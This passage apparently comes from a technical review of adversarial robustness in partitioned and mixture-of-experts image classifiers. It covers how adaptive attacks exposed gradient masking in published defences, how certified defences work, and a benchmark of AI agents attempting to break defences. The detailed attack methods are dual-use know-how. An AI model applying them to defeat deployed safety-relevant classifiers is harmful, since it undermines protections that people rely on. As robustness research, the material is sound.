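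The evaluator can also change how the code computes gradients without changing any prediction. This leaves real robustness the same, because robustness depends only on the predictions. If accuracy under attack falls sharply when a soft approximation replaces the router's own derivative, the earlier score was high partly because the attack had poor gradients.

If a robustness gain survives every attack but appears only after adversarial training, the partition may have helped the network to learn and be unnecessary afterwards. To test this, the evaluator can send every image to one fixed expert and repeat the attacks. If that expert alone is as robust as the whole network, the router contributes nothing to robustness at test time. Pavlitska and colleagues found that some single experts were as robust as the whole network under PGD.

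## Results of adaptive attacks on divided and combined networks

Adaptive attacks have broken most of the defences researchers have tried them on. Few of those defences were partitioned networks in the strict sense, but several switch off some units or combine the outputs of separate classifiers, and partitioned networks depend on the same operations.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 relied on masked gradients. One of them was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without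 the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used in training was too weak.

The designers' own results contained a warning sign. The white-box attack lowered accuracy only to 80%, but images made to fool a different network lowered it to 67%.

Both defences without masked gradients used adversarial training. The plain version kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% at ε = 0.015, close to the 16% its designers had claimed.

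Among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues overcame in 2020, four are close relatives of partitioned networks:

| Defence | How it divides or combines | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | Only the most active units in each layer pass on a signal | 50.0% at ε = 8/255 | 0.16% at ε = 8/255 |
| Error-correcting codes | Separate yes-or-no classifiers spell out a code for each class | 57% at ε = 0.031 | Under 5% at ε = 0.031 |
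| Ensemble diversity | Several networks learn to rank the wrong classes differently | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Three networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of k-winners-take-all that kept a tenth of the units in each layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which units win, and the loss jumps each time this happens. The loss is nearly flat between jumps, so the gradient only describes a region much narrower than the perturbation budget. They found these jumps within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range, while the budget was about 3%.

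An attack that averaged gradients found the hidden mistakes. At each of 100 steps, it estimated the gradient from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, spread over a distance comparable to the perturbation budget. Averaging largely cancelled out the jumps and left the general trend. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and to nearly 0% for the adversarially trained one. The same averaging might fail against a router whose choice seldom changes under random noise.

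The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all relied partly on transfer attacks from an independently trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A transfer attack therefore usually cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less, and its failure is only weak evidence that a partitioned network is robust.

Error-correcting codes resemble division by class. Each classifier makes a different yes-or-no decision, such as whether the image belongs to an arbitrary group of classes. The outputs form a code, and the network picks the class whose code is nearest. Since the classifiers have different tasks, an image that fools one should be less likely to fool the others.

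The program combined the classifiers by squashing each output into the range from 0 to 1, taking its logarithm and applying a softmax. The attack's loss then took another logarithm. These operations partly cancel out mathematically, but computing them made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm, and replaced the loss with one based on differences between scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes with five restarts brought it below 5%.

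A test with a large budget could have revealed the problem. The network kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, and its designers cited the falling curve as evidence against masking. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give every image the same answer, which is right 10% of the time with ten equally common classes, so nearly 30 points of its score were due to the attack's failure.

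The ensemble trained for diversity had no component that hid the gradient, but its designers had run PGD for too short a time, with only ten steps of ε/10. Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used an attack that starts from a misclassified image, as the Boundary Attack does. After several repetitions, it had fooled the ensemble on every remaining image.

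Two of EMPIR's three networks round their weights and activations to a few bits. Rounding has no useful derivative, but the designers' code already included a substitute, and Tramèr and colleagues don't identify what else had weakened the original attack. They averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD instead of 40. Averaging is not the ideal objective, because two wrong votes are enough to fool the ensemble, but the attack worked. The two accuracies in the table are for different budgets, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so the 13.5% reported at ε = 0.1 was at least 12 points too high.

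### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere in 2024. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds the stack to one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. The classifiers are separate, but they share most of the layers that produce their inputs.

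The defence scored highly under AutoAttack, and other results also made it look promising. Its designers reported clean accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They also ran an attack with no perturbation limit, starting from a blank image and targeting a chosen class. When the target was a cat, the resulting image had recognisable cat-like features. Many robust networks have similarly interpretable gradients, and the attack's success suggested that it could optimise through the defence.

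Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the designers' code and attacked it at ε = 8/255. They first checked for gradient masking in two ways. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum. In the binarisation test, the original attack scored 60%, far below the 95% pass mark.

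CrossMax was the other obstacle. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers. The final score for a class is the third-highest of its adjusted values. For any image, this score comes from a single layer's classifier, apart from the subtracted maximums. The gradient therefore leaves out most of the other classifiers until the ranking changes, just as the gradient of a hard router leaves out the experts that did not run.

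Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, to which every classifier contributes, and found this version easy to attack. To test whether CrossMax was still a real source of robustness, they gave the original the images that had fooled the averaged version. Many of them fooled it too, which showed that CrossMax had been hiding those mistakes without correcting them.

The table gives accuracy under successive attacks. From the second PGD row on, each attack adds to the one above it.

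| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaged version, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, a margin loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one using Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

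Even plain PGD outperformed AutoAttack, probably because its many steps evened out some of the noise. No step in the table required a new technique.

The results come from 100 images per dataset, and the accuracies varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs. An undefended network would score about 0%, so the remaining 11% accuracy may reflect a small amount of real robustness, or a better attack may remove it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher figures for larger and adversarially trained versions but had not released them, so Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

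The first version of the attack ran in several stages, and its code mistakenly measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Each stage could add another 8/255, so the final perturbations were ten times the defence's budget. An attack that can change each pixel by 80/255, almost a third of the full range, shows very little about robustness at 8/255. Fort found the bug, and the corrected paper contains new results as well as those of a second team that had evaluated the defence independently. For the new PGD attack, one program saves the adversarial images and a separate one tests them against the original defence and data.

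### A front end with no obvious cause of masking

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, by Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, reports gradient masking in a network without randomness or selection rules, two familiar causes of masking. The researchers placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained image classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and consists of ordinary convolutional layers and a skip connection, which carries the image directly past those layers.

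They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on PGD images, for at most one epoch and with a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. The denoiser learned to leave images almost unchanged, so clean accuracy stayed the same, and nearly any image that fooled the classifier alone would probably fool the combined network too.

They also tested random ensembles, which pick one of three such networks each time they receive an image. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

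| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| Classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three classifiers | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stopped PGD but not Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Choosing a network at random stopped Square Attack but not PGD. Square Attack searches for changes that improve its result, and with random choice an apparent improvement may be due only to which network was used. An ensemble that combined front ends with random choice resisted both attacks, although it had almost no real robustness. BPDA broke it by computing gradients as if the front ends were not there.

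The gap between the results of standard and adaptive attacks was widest when the classifiers had some adversarial training. Boytsov and colleagues trained three classifiers with a budget of 2/255, gave each a front end and attacked the random ensemble at 8/255. The ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under a combination of Square Attack and the version of AutoAttack for random networks. They then made adversarial images for the classifiers alone and passed them through the full networks, which reduced accuracy to 18.2%. The best network on RobustBench at the time had 71.1%, so the 90.8% should have aroused suspicion by itself. The 90.8% and 18.2% figures come from 500 images, with margins of error of 2.5 and 3.6 points respectively at 99% confidence.

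Random choice alone can also make PGD overestimate robustness if the networks differ enough. Boytsov and colleagues built an ensemble from three different architectures, each adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255 and none with a front end. The members averaged 30% accuracy when PGD attacked them individually, but the ensemble kept 64% when PGD attacked it with one random draw per step. The standard remedy worked in this case, as the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many draws reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

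A smooth network can still mislead PGD, as the steep soft gate did in the two-expert example, and a skip connection does not prevent this. If r(x) is the correction that the denoiser subtracts from the image, and h is the classifier's loss, then the gradient of the whole is

$$\nabla_x\, h(x-r(x)) = \big(I-J_r(x)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla h ,$$

where J_r is the matrix of the correction's derivatives. The skip connection contributes the identity matrix I, which passes the classifier's own gradient through unchanged. The other term can outweigh it, because a correction can be very small and still have a steep slope.

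Suppose the denoiser subtracts r(x) = 0.01 sin(500x) from each pixel. No pixel changes by more than 0.01, a third of the attack budget. But the slope of the output is 1 − 5 cos(500x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative for about 44% of pixel values. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so at a typical step it would push about 44% of the pixels the wrong way. The classifier behind the denoiser is still as easy to fool as before. Moving a pixel to the edge of the budget shifts the denoised value by at least 0.011 in the intended direction. An attacker who ignores the sine term and uses a slope of 1 finds that direction immediately.

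This example shows that a smooth network with a skip connection can mask its gradient, but the real front ends may do so in another way. Boytsov and colleagues ruled out numerical faults but did not establish the cause. Training may have encouraged the masking, because the denoiser could lower its training loss by making PGD fail but could do little to correct the frozen classifier's mistakes while leaving images nearly unchanged. Training may also have encouraged masking in the routers that Chen and colleagues trained against PGD, which had unprotected experts behind them.

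### Defences that held up better

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that recognises an object from its parts. A segmenter assigns each pixel to an object part or the background, and a tiny second network predicts the class from the resulting map alone. The design divides the information that reaches the final classifier, but most of the computation is shared because one segmenter finds all the parts.

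After adversarial training, the best part-based network kept 39.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled parts. An ordinary ResNet-50 of similar size kept 37.7%. Their clean accuracy differed more, at 85.6% for the part-based network and 74.7% for ResNet-50. Sitawarin and colleagues also used TRADES to train networks with about 91% clean accuracy. Of these, the best part-based network kept 24.1% accuracy under attack, while ResNet-50 kept only 7.7%.

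The team made every operation differentiable, including one that draws soft boxes around the parts, and aimed extra attacks at the segmenter. One targeted the part map and the final answer at the same time and did worse than ordinary PGD. Another targeted the map first and then continued against the whole network. A few versions of it beat PGD, but none beat AutoAttack. The team included Carlini and Wagner, who had worked on the 2018 re-evaluation, which makes a careless test less likely, but it was still testing its own design.

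A control experiment separated the effect of the architecture from that of the part labels. Trained without the labels, the same network had 76.9% clean accuracy and 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the labels raised clean accuracy by almost 9 points and left robust accuracy about the same. The architecture therefore accounts for the gain of about 2 points in robust accuracy, and the labels account for most of the gain in clean accuracy.

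The result does not necessarily hold for other part-based designs. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) warns that the robustness of one such design, ROCK, may have been overestimated because ROCK includes a non-differentiable process.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examines a defence that compresses and restores each ImageNet photograph before passing it to an ordinary classifier, which is intended to remove the perturbation. Some compression models replace the detail they discard with invented but realistic detail, such as the texture of leaves. Räber and colleagues tested whether this added detail makes the classifier harder to attack.

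One of the less realistic models, Hyperprior, was a useful check on their methods. Its accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 8/255 was 78.72%, about the same as with no attack. PGD did no worse when they replaced the model's gradient with random numbers, so the real gradient had been useless. When they instead took the gradient from a second network trained to imitate the compression, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

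They used the same methods on CRDR, a compression model with adjustable realism. At its high setting, accuracy at ε = 8/255 was:

| Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CRDR itself | 23.92% |
| A network trained to imitate CRDR | 26.64% |
| Identity function in place of CRDR | 50.77% |
| CRDR at another realism setting | 21.18% |

The attacks meant to expose masking gained less than 3 points over ordinary PGD, and Räber and colleagues conclude that masking does not explain CRDR's resistance. But these attacks took only ten steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, they increased the number of steps for ordinary PGD:

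| Steps | High realism | Low realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.36% | 8.56% |
| 50 | 10.86% | 3.12% |
| 100 | 8.86% | 2.42% |
| 200 | 7.46% | 1.70% |
| 400 | 6.46% | 1.52% |

The ten-step attack therefore overestimated the robustness of the high-realism setting by at least 18 points, since accuracy was still falling at 400 steps. The loss surface was also about six times rougher with CRDR than without it, which suggests some gradient masking at both settings. High realism still helped after 400 steps, though less than before, with the classifier keeping about 10% of its clean accuracy at the high setting and 3% at the low one. Räber and colleagues also added CRDR to the top eleven networks on RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

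The evidence for part-based networks is stronger because their score comes from AutoAttack and no specially designed attack lowered it. Both teams attacked the component most likely to mask the gradient and published the results of attacks that failed. Räber and colleagues also showed that their methods could detect masking in a known case. The broken defences had mostly lacked such tests. Their designers had stopped PGD early or used attacks that did not suit the defence.

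### Independent tests of partitioned networks

Independent teams have run adaptive attacks on k-winners-take-all, the three ensembles from 2020, Ensemble Everything Everywhere and stochastic activation pruning. All of these defences select or combine parts, but none has a learned router that sends images to experts.

The evidence for networks with routers is more limited. The robustness figures for V-MoE, RT-ER and the nine-expert system in *Divided We Fall* come from the systems' own designers. Two other teams retested AdvMoE to compare it with their own designs, but they used PGD and AutoAttack rather than an attack built around its routers. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* attacked a router and its experts together, but it too was presenting a defence. The Decomposable Spiking Neural Network has no published robustness figure.

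### Can AI agents run these attacks?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that breaking a single defence does not usually count as a research contribution, so researchers have little incentive to re-examine defences one at a time, and attack papers tend to cover many at once. Their benchmark measures whether AI agents can break defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its clean value.

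The benchmark contains 51 defences in their published research code and another 24 that Google had rewritten as exercises for students. Two language models from the company Anthropic did best:

| Model | Research code | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 51 | 18 of 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 of 51 (about 21%) | 13 of 24 |

The agents worked in four stages, which shows where they failed. On the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 defences to run as a single function from image to prediction. It made 22 of these differentiable and carried out a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. Many failures were unrelated to robustness. For instance, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

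Masked gradients caused most of the problems in the later stages. In one case, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable defence in a custom function and gave it an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels. The program ran, but the gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. When PGD could take steps but made no progress because of masking, the agent never found the remedy. Giving the models an earlier paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not significantly raise their success rate.

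These scores date from March 2025. AI agents have become far better at long programming tasks since then, so the 21% is a baseline, not an estimate of what current agents can do.

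## Proofs of robustness from divided inputs

A partitioned network can be proved robust when each part sees only some of the pixels and the attacker can change only a limited number of them. No later attack within that limit can overturn such a proof, called a certificate.

### Counting votes

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, propose feature partition aggregation, which splits the pixels of an image into disjoint sets and trains one submodel on each set. The submodels vote, and the class with the most votes wins. Each pixel reaches only one submodel, so an attacker who changes r pixels can alter at most r votes.

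The most damaging alteration takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Let c₁ and c₂ be their votes, and let t be 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not. The prediction then survives any change to

$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{c_1-c_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

pixels. Suppose 25 submodels vote 17 to 8. The gap is 9, so r is 4 whichever class would win a tie. Four altered votes leave the leader ahead by 13 to 12, and a fifth reverses the result to 12 to 13.

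The argument holds however the attacker finds the changes and however large they are, so masked gradients cannot affect it. It holds even if changing one pixel lets the attacker choose a submodel's vote. The same count covers tampering with the training data, because an attacker who controls one pixel position in every training image and in the test image still affects only one submodel.

In plain voting, submodels that chose neither of the top two classes don't help decide between them. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a run-off, in which every submodel votes for one of the two leading classes. This raises the median guarantee on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13.

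### The cost in clean accuracy

The table compares feature partition aggregation with randomised ablation, an earlier method that classifies many copies of an image, each with all but a few random pixels hidden, and takes the most common answer. A median of 13 pixels means that, for at least half of the test images, the answer is correct and no change to 13 or fewer pixels can alter it.

| Dataset | Method | Median certified pixels | Clean accuracy |
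|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Feature partition aggregation | 13 | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature partition aggregation | 10 | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Randomised ablation | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | Feature partition aggregation | 12 | 87.2% |
| MNIST | Feature partition aggregation | 10 | 96.1% |
| MNIST | Randomised ablation | 10 | 93.1% |

The conventional CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had 94.78% clean accuracy, about 20 to 32 points more than the partitioned ones. Some of that difference may arise because the submodels are small, quickly trained networks, but most of it is probably due to how little of the image each one receives. The version with a median of 13 pixels has 115 submodels for 1,024 pixels, or about nine pixels each. No submodel can use a combination of pixels from two different sets. Hammoudeh and Lowd reduced the loss of accuracy by spacing each submodel's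 pixels evenly across the image, which raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points compared with dividing the pixels randomly.

More submodels allow larger guarantees but leave each one with fewer pixels. With 180 submodels, the method certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against any change to 24 pixels.

### Certificates against patches

An attacker who sticks a small label on a real object changes a compact patch of pixels instead of scattered ones. A proof can use this compactness if each submodel sees a vertical strip at least five pixels wide, because a patch of 5 × 5 pixels then touches at most two strips. If each submodel's pixels are instead spread evenly across the image, the same patch can reach 25 submodels.

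The advantage depends on the shape of the patch, since a wide, flat patch crosses many vertical strips. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method, feature partition aggregation, with a patch defence called derandomised smoothing on rectangles of 24 pixels. Derandomised smoothing certified between 0% and 72.7% of images depending on the rectangle's proportions, while feature partition aggregation certified 41.6% for every shape.

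PatchGuard (2021) uses a single network in which each feature depends on only a small region of the image. An adversarial patch can therefore corrupt only a few features, and the defence masks suspicious ones. Requiring such features restricts the choice of architecture.

PatchCleanser, from 2022, works with any image classifier. It covers part of the image with a square mask, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The masks overlap enough that at least one hides the whole adversarial patch, wherever it is. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

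This is enough because, in an attacked version of a certified image, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, and adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged. A mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong label, but adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct one. PatchCleanser accepts a minority prediction only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority prediction. A wrong minority prediction always fails this test and a correct one from the hiding mask always passes, so the final label is correct.

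On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Its certified accuracy was much lower on traffic signs until Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) changed the classifier's training in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had 99.2% clean accuracy, but PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of the images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. A single mask could hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

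Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on images with two masks applied, often over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The figures come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting. Each certificate required 666 predictions, one for each mask and each pair of masks.

Robustness is easier to certify if the defence only has to warn of an attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certified nearly all the ImageNet images that its classifier labelled correctly, but this guarantees only that a harmful patch triggers a warning, not that the system recovers the correct label.

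PatchCleanser certifies robustness to patches by running one undivided classifier on many masked copies of the image, which suggests that a patch certificate does not require dividing the network. The proof requires some predictions that the patch cannot influence, and either masks or separate submodels can provide them.

### Why the vote count fails for ℓ∞ attacks

The vote certificate covers a limited number of changed pixels, each changed by any amount. Even a unanimous vote of 115 submodels tolerates only 57 changed pixels, but an ℓ∞ attacker may change all 1,024. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing at ε = 8/255, or even at 1/255.

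The reason is that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget doesn't have to choose between submodels. Suppose that fooling any one submodel requires an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 to its own pixels. Because the submodels share no pixels, fooling k of them requires a total length of

$$0.5\sqrt{k}.$$

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can fool four submodels but not five, so the vote of 17 to 8 would survive. Suppose instead that an attacker can fool any submodel by changing each of its pixels by 4/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is then enough to fool all 25 at once, because changing one submodel's pixels doesn't reduce the budget for the others.

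The submodels may still resist changes of this size. If a separate proof showed that 13 of the 25 vote for the right class under every change within the ℓ∞ budget, the majority vote would be guaranteed correct. But this would also hold if each submodel saw the whole image, so the disjoint inputs would add nothing to the proof.

### Proofs that cover ℓ∞ budgets

Interval bound propagation computes limits on a network's outputs that hold for every permitted image. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. For example, if two inputs both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output of a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. At the last layer, the method subtracts the upper limit on each rival class's score from the lower limit on the true class's score. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*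 certifies an image only if the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive for every rival.

The limits usually widen from layer to layer because the method ignores relationships between units, so a robust network can fail certification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that this is common after adversarial training, which produces networks that are hard to verify. Recent methods, including theirs, train on adversarial examples and interval bounds together. A fair comparison of certified accuracy would require training both a partitioned network and its dense counterpart this way.

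Exact verification avoids loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Once the verifier fixes whether each unit's input is positive or negative, the network is linear and easy to check. The number of cases can double with every unit, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

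Modern verifiers combine the two approaches, using bounds to rule out most cases and splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, works this way and uses an exact optimisation method for smaller networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

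A designer can also limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer. If no layer can increase the largest difference between corresponding values in two inputs, no score can change by more than ε. The margin can then fall by at most 2ε, so at ε = 8/255 any correctly classified image with a margin above 0.063 is safe. A layer's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is its largest sum of absolute weights into one unit, so removing the connections between experts can lower the constant but never raise it. But the margin may shrink too, and an undivided network can meet the same limit with smaller weights.

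### Are isolated class pathways easier to verify?

Isolated class pathways seem to suit verification because the margin between two classes depends on only two experts, so a verifier can ignore the others. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which simplifying a network's structure made verification scale better.

How much this helps depends on the size of the shared front end. In the CIFAR-10 version of the Decomposable Spiking Neural Network, whose class experts share convolutional layers, each expert has ten hidden units. Comparing two classes therefore involves 20 of the 100 expert units. But the three convolutional layers apply 64 filters to grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, which makes

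$$64\times(32^2+16^2+8^2)=86{,}016$$

units. The partition removes 80 units from a problem with more than 86,000. Verifying the spiking version would be harder still, because each spiking unit makes a new threshold decision at each of 100 time steps.

Bounding the two scores separately can also give a looser bound than bounding their difference. Suppose a shared feature u can take any value from 0 to 1, the true class scores 0.5 + u, and its rival scores u. The margin is always 0.5. But separate bounds only show that the true class scores at least 0.5 and the rival at most 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the image cannot be certified this way.

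*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a remedy, which is to add a layer that computes the quantity of interest and then bound its output. In an undivided network, both scores can depend on u through the same hidden unit. The new layer subtracts one score from the other, so u cancels and the bound becomes 0.5.

This remedy can fail when the experts are isolated. Each expert has its own hidden unit that copies u, and interval arithmetic, the simplest method, treats the two copies as if they could take different values. The bound stays at −0.5 even with the extra layer, so isolating the experts can make a robust network harder to certify with this method. Methods such as α,β-CROWN can do better because they express bounds as linear functions of earlier layers and so can trace both copies back to u.

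### When separate bounds are exact

Bounding each part's output separately works well if the parts share no inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study networks that sum the outputs of several small networks, each reading only a few features. In one example, two parts share an input that can be 0 or 1. The parts contribute −2 and 3 if it is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1. Adding the worst value from each part gives a lower bound of −4, although the two worst values cannot occur together.

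If no two parts share an input, every part can reach its worst value at the same time under an ℓ∞ budget, so adding the parts' exact bounds gives the exact bound for the whole. Refaeli and colleagues obtain this property by merging parts that share features, which is useful only if the merged groups stay small. They wanted to find the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees a prediction while the other features vary within a budget. An empty set would be an ordinary robustness certificate. They applied the method to nine tabular datasets, not to images.

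The same principle gives fast, exact proofs for some ensembles of decision trees. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) train trees whose thresholds for any shared feature are so far apart that an attacker can exploit the feature in at most one tree. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can therefore do the most damage possible to every tree at once. The verifier finds the worst output the attacker can cause in each tree, adds these outputs and checks whether the prediction changes. Its running time is proportional to the size of the ensemble.

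Under most other norms, the attacker must divide the budget between the trees, and finding the best division is NP-hard. This exact check is easy under ℓ∞ because the attacker can use the full budget on every tree independently, which is also why the vote certificate fails. The check may still show that the ensemble is not robust.

Experts for separate classes usually don't meet the condition, because recognising a cat and recognising a dog both require the whole image. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), which introduced the restricted trees, left neural networks to future work.

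No published work appears to verify the robustness of a neural network with isolated class experts. Bazhenov and colleagues describe their pathways as formally verifiable, but the only verification they report is running the spiking network on test images. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) comes somewhat closer by formally verifying networks made of logic gates, whose output bits form one block per class. Grouping the outputs does not isolate the gates that feed them, so the paper does not test separate pathways.

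### Randomised smoothing and routed networks

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. The certificate applies to this averaged classifier, not to the original network. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the most common answer has a probability of at least p, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

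can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.25.

This is far from enough for the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The smoothing test in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the model classified all 10,000 copies the same way, the test could certify a radius of only about 0.8, which covers an ℓ∞ budget of less than 4/255. More noise would allow a larger radius but would make the images harder to classify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes the small radii under ℓ∞ to theoretical limits.

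The proof uses only the network's predictions, so it works the same way for partitioned and undivided networks. If a smoothed partitioned network had higher certified accuracy than its smoothed dense counterpart, that would show that it classifies noisy images better, but not that the partition made the original network robust.

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that smoothing becomes unreliable when a language model has a router, because changing a word can change which experts run. The researchers tested certificates meant to guarantee that a model's answer would stay the same if an attacker changed a limited number of words. On one sentiment task, an existing method certified 94 of 100 inputs, but attacks broke 33% of those certificates.

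Their alternative first certifies that the router will keep choosing experts from a particular pool, then certifies the network's answer when it is restricted to that pool. Requiring the router to choose exactly the same experts certified no inputs. With a pool of 12 of the 60 experts, the method certified 64 inputs, and attacks broke 6% of the certificates.

The original certificates more likely failed because of a constant in the certification rule than because of the router. A network with a deterministic router is still one fixed function from input to answer, which is all that smoothing requires. The constant depends on the attacked text, and Wang, Gao and colleagues estimate it from samples. It is a probability, so it can be as high as 1. In their tests, each copy of the text kept about 80% of its words. To certify even one changed word, the gap between the probabilities of the top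 two answers must then exceed 1.6 times the constant. The gap cannot be larger than 1, so a certificate is possible only if the constant is below about 0.63. An estimate that is too low can produce a certificate that the proof does not support.

A bound-based verifier for an image network with a hard router must either prove that the router makes the same choice for every image within the ℓ∞ budget or verify every expert that the router could select. In the earlier two-expert example, the budget crosses into expert B's region, so the verifier would have to check B and would find the mistake that PGD missed.
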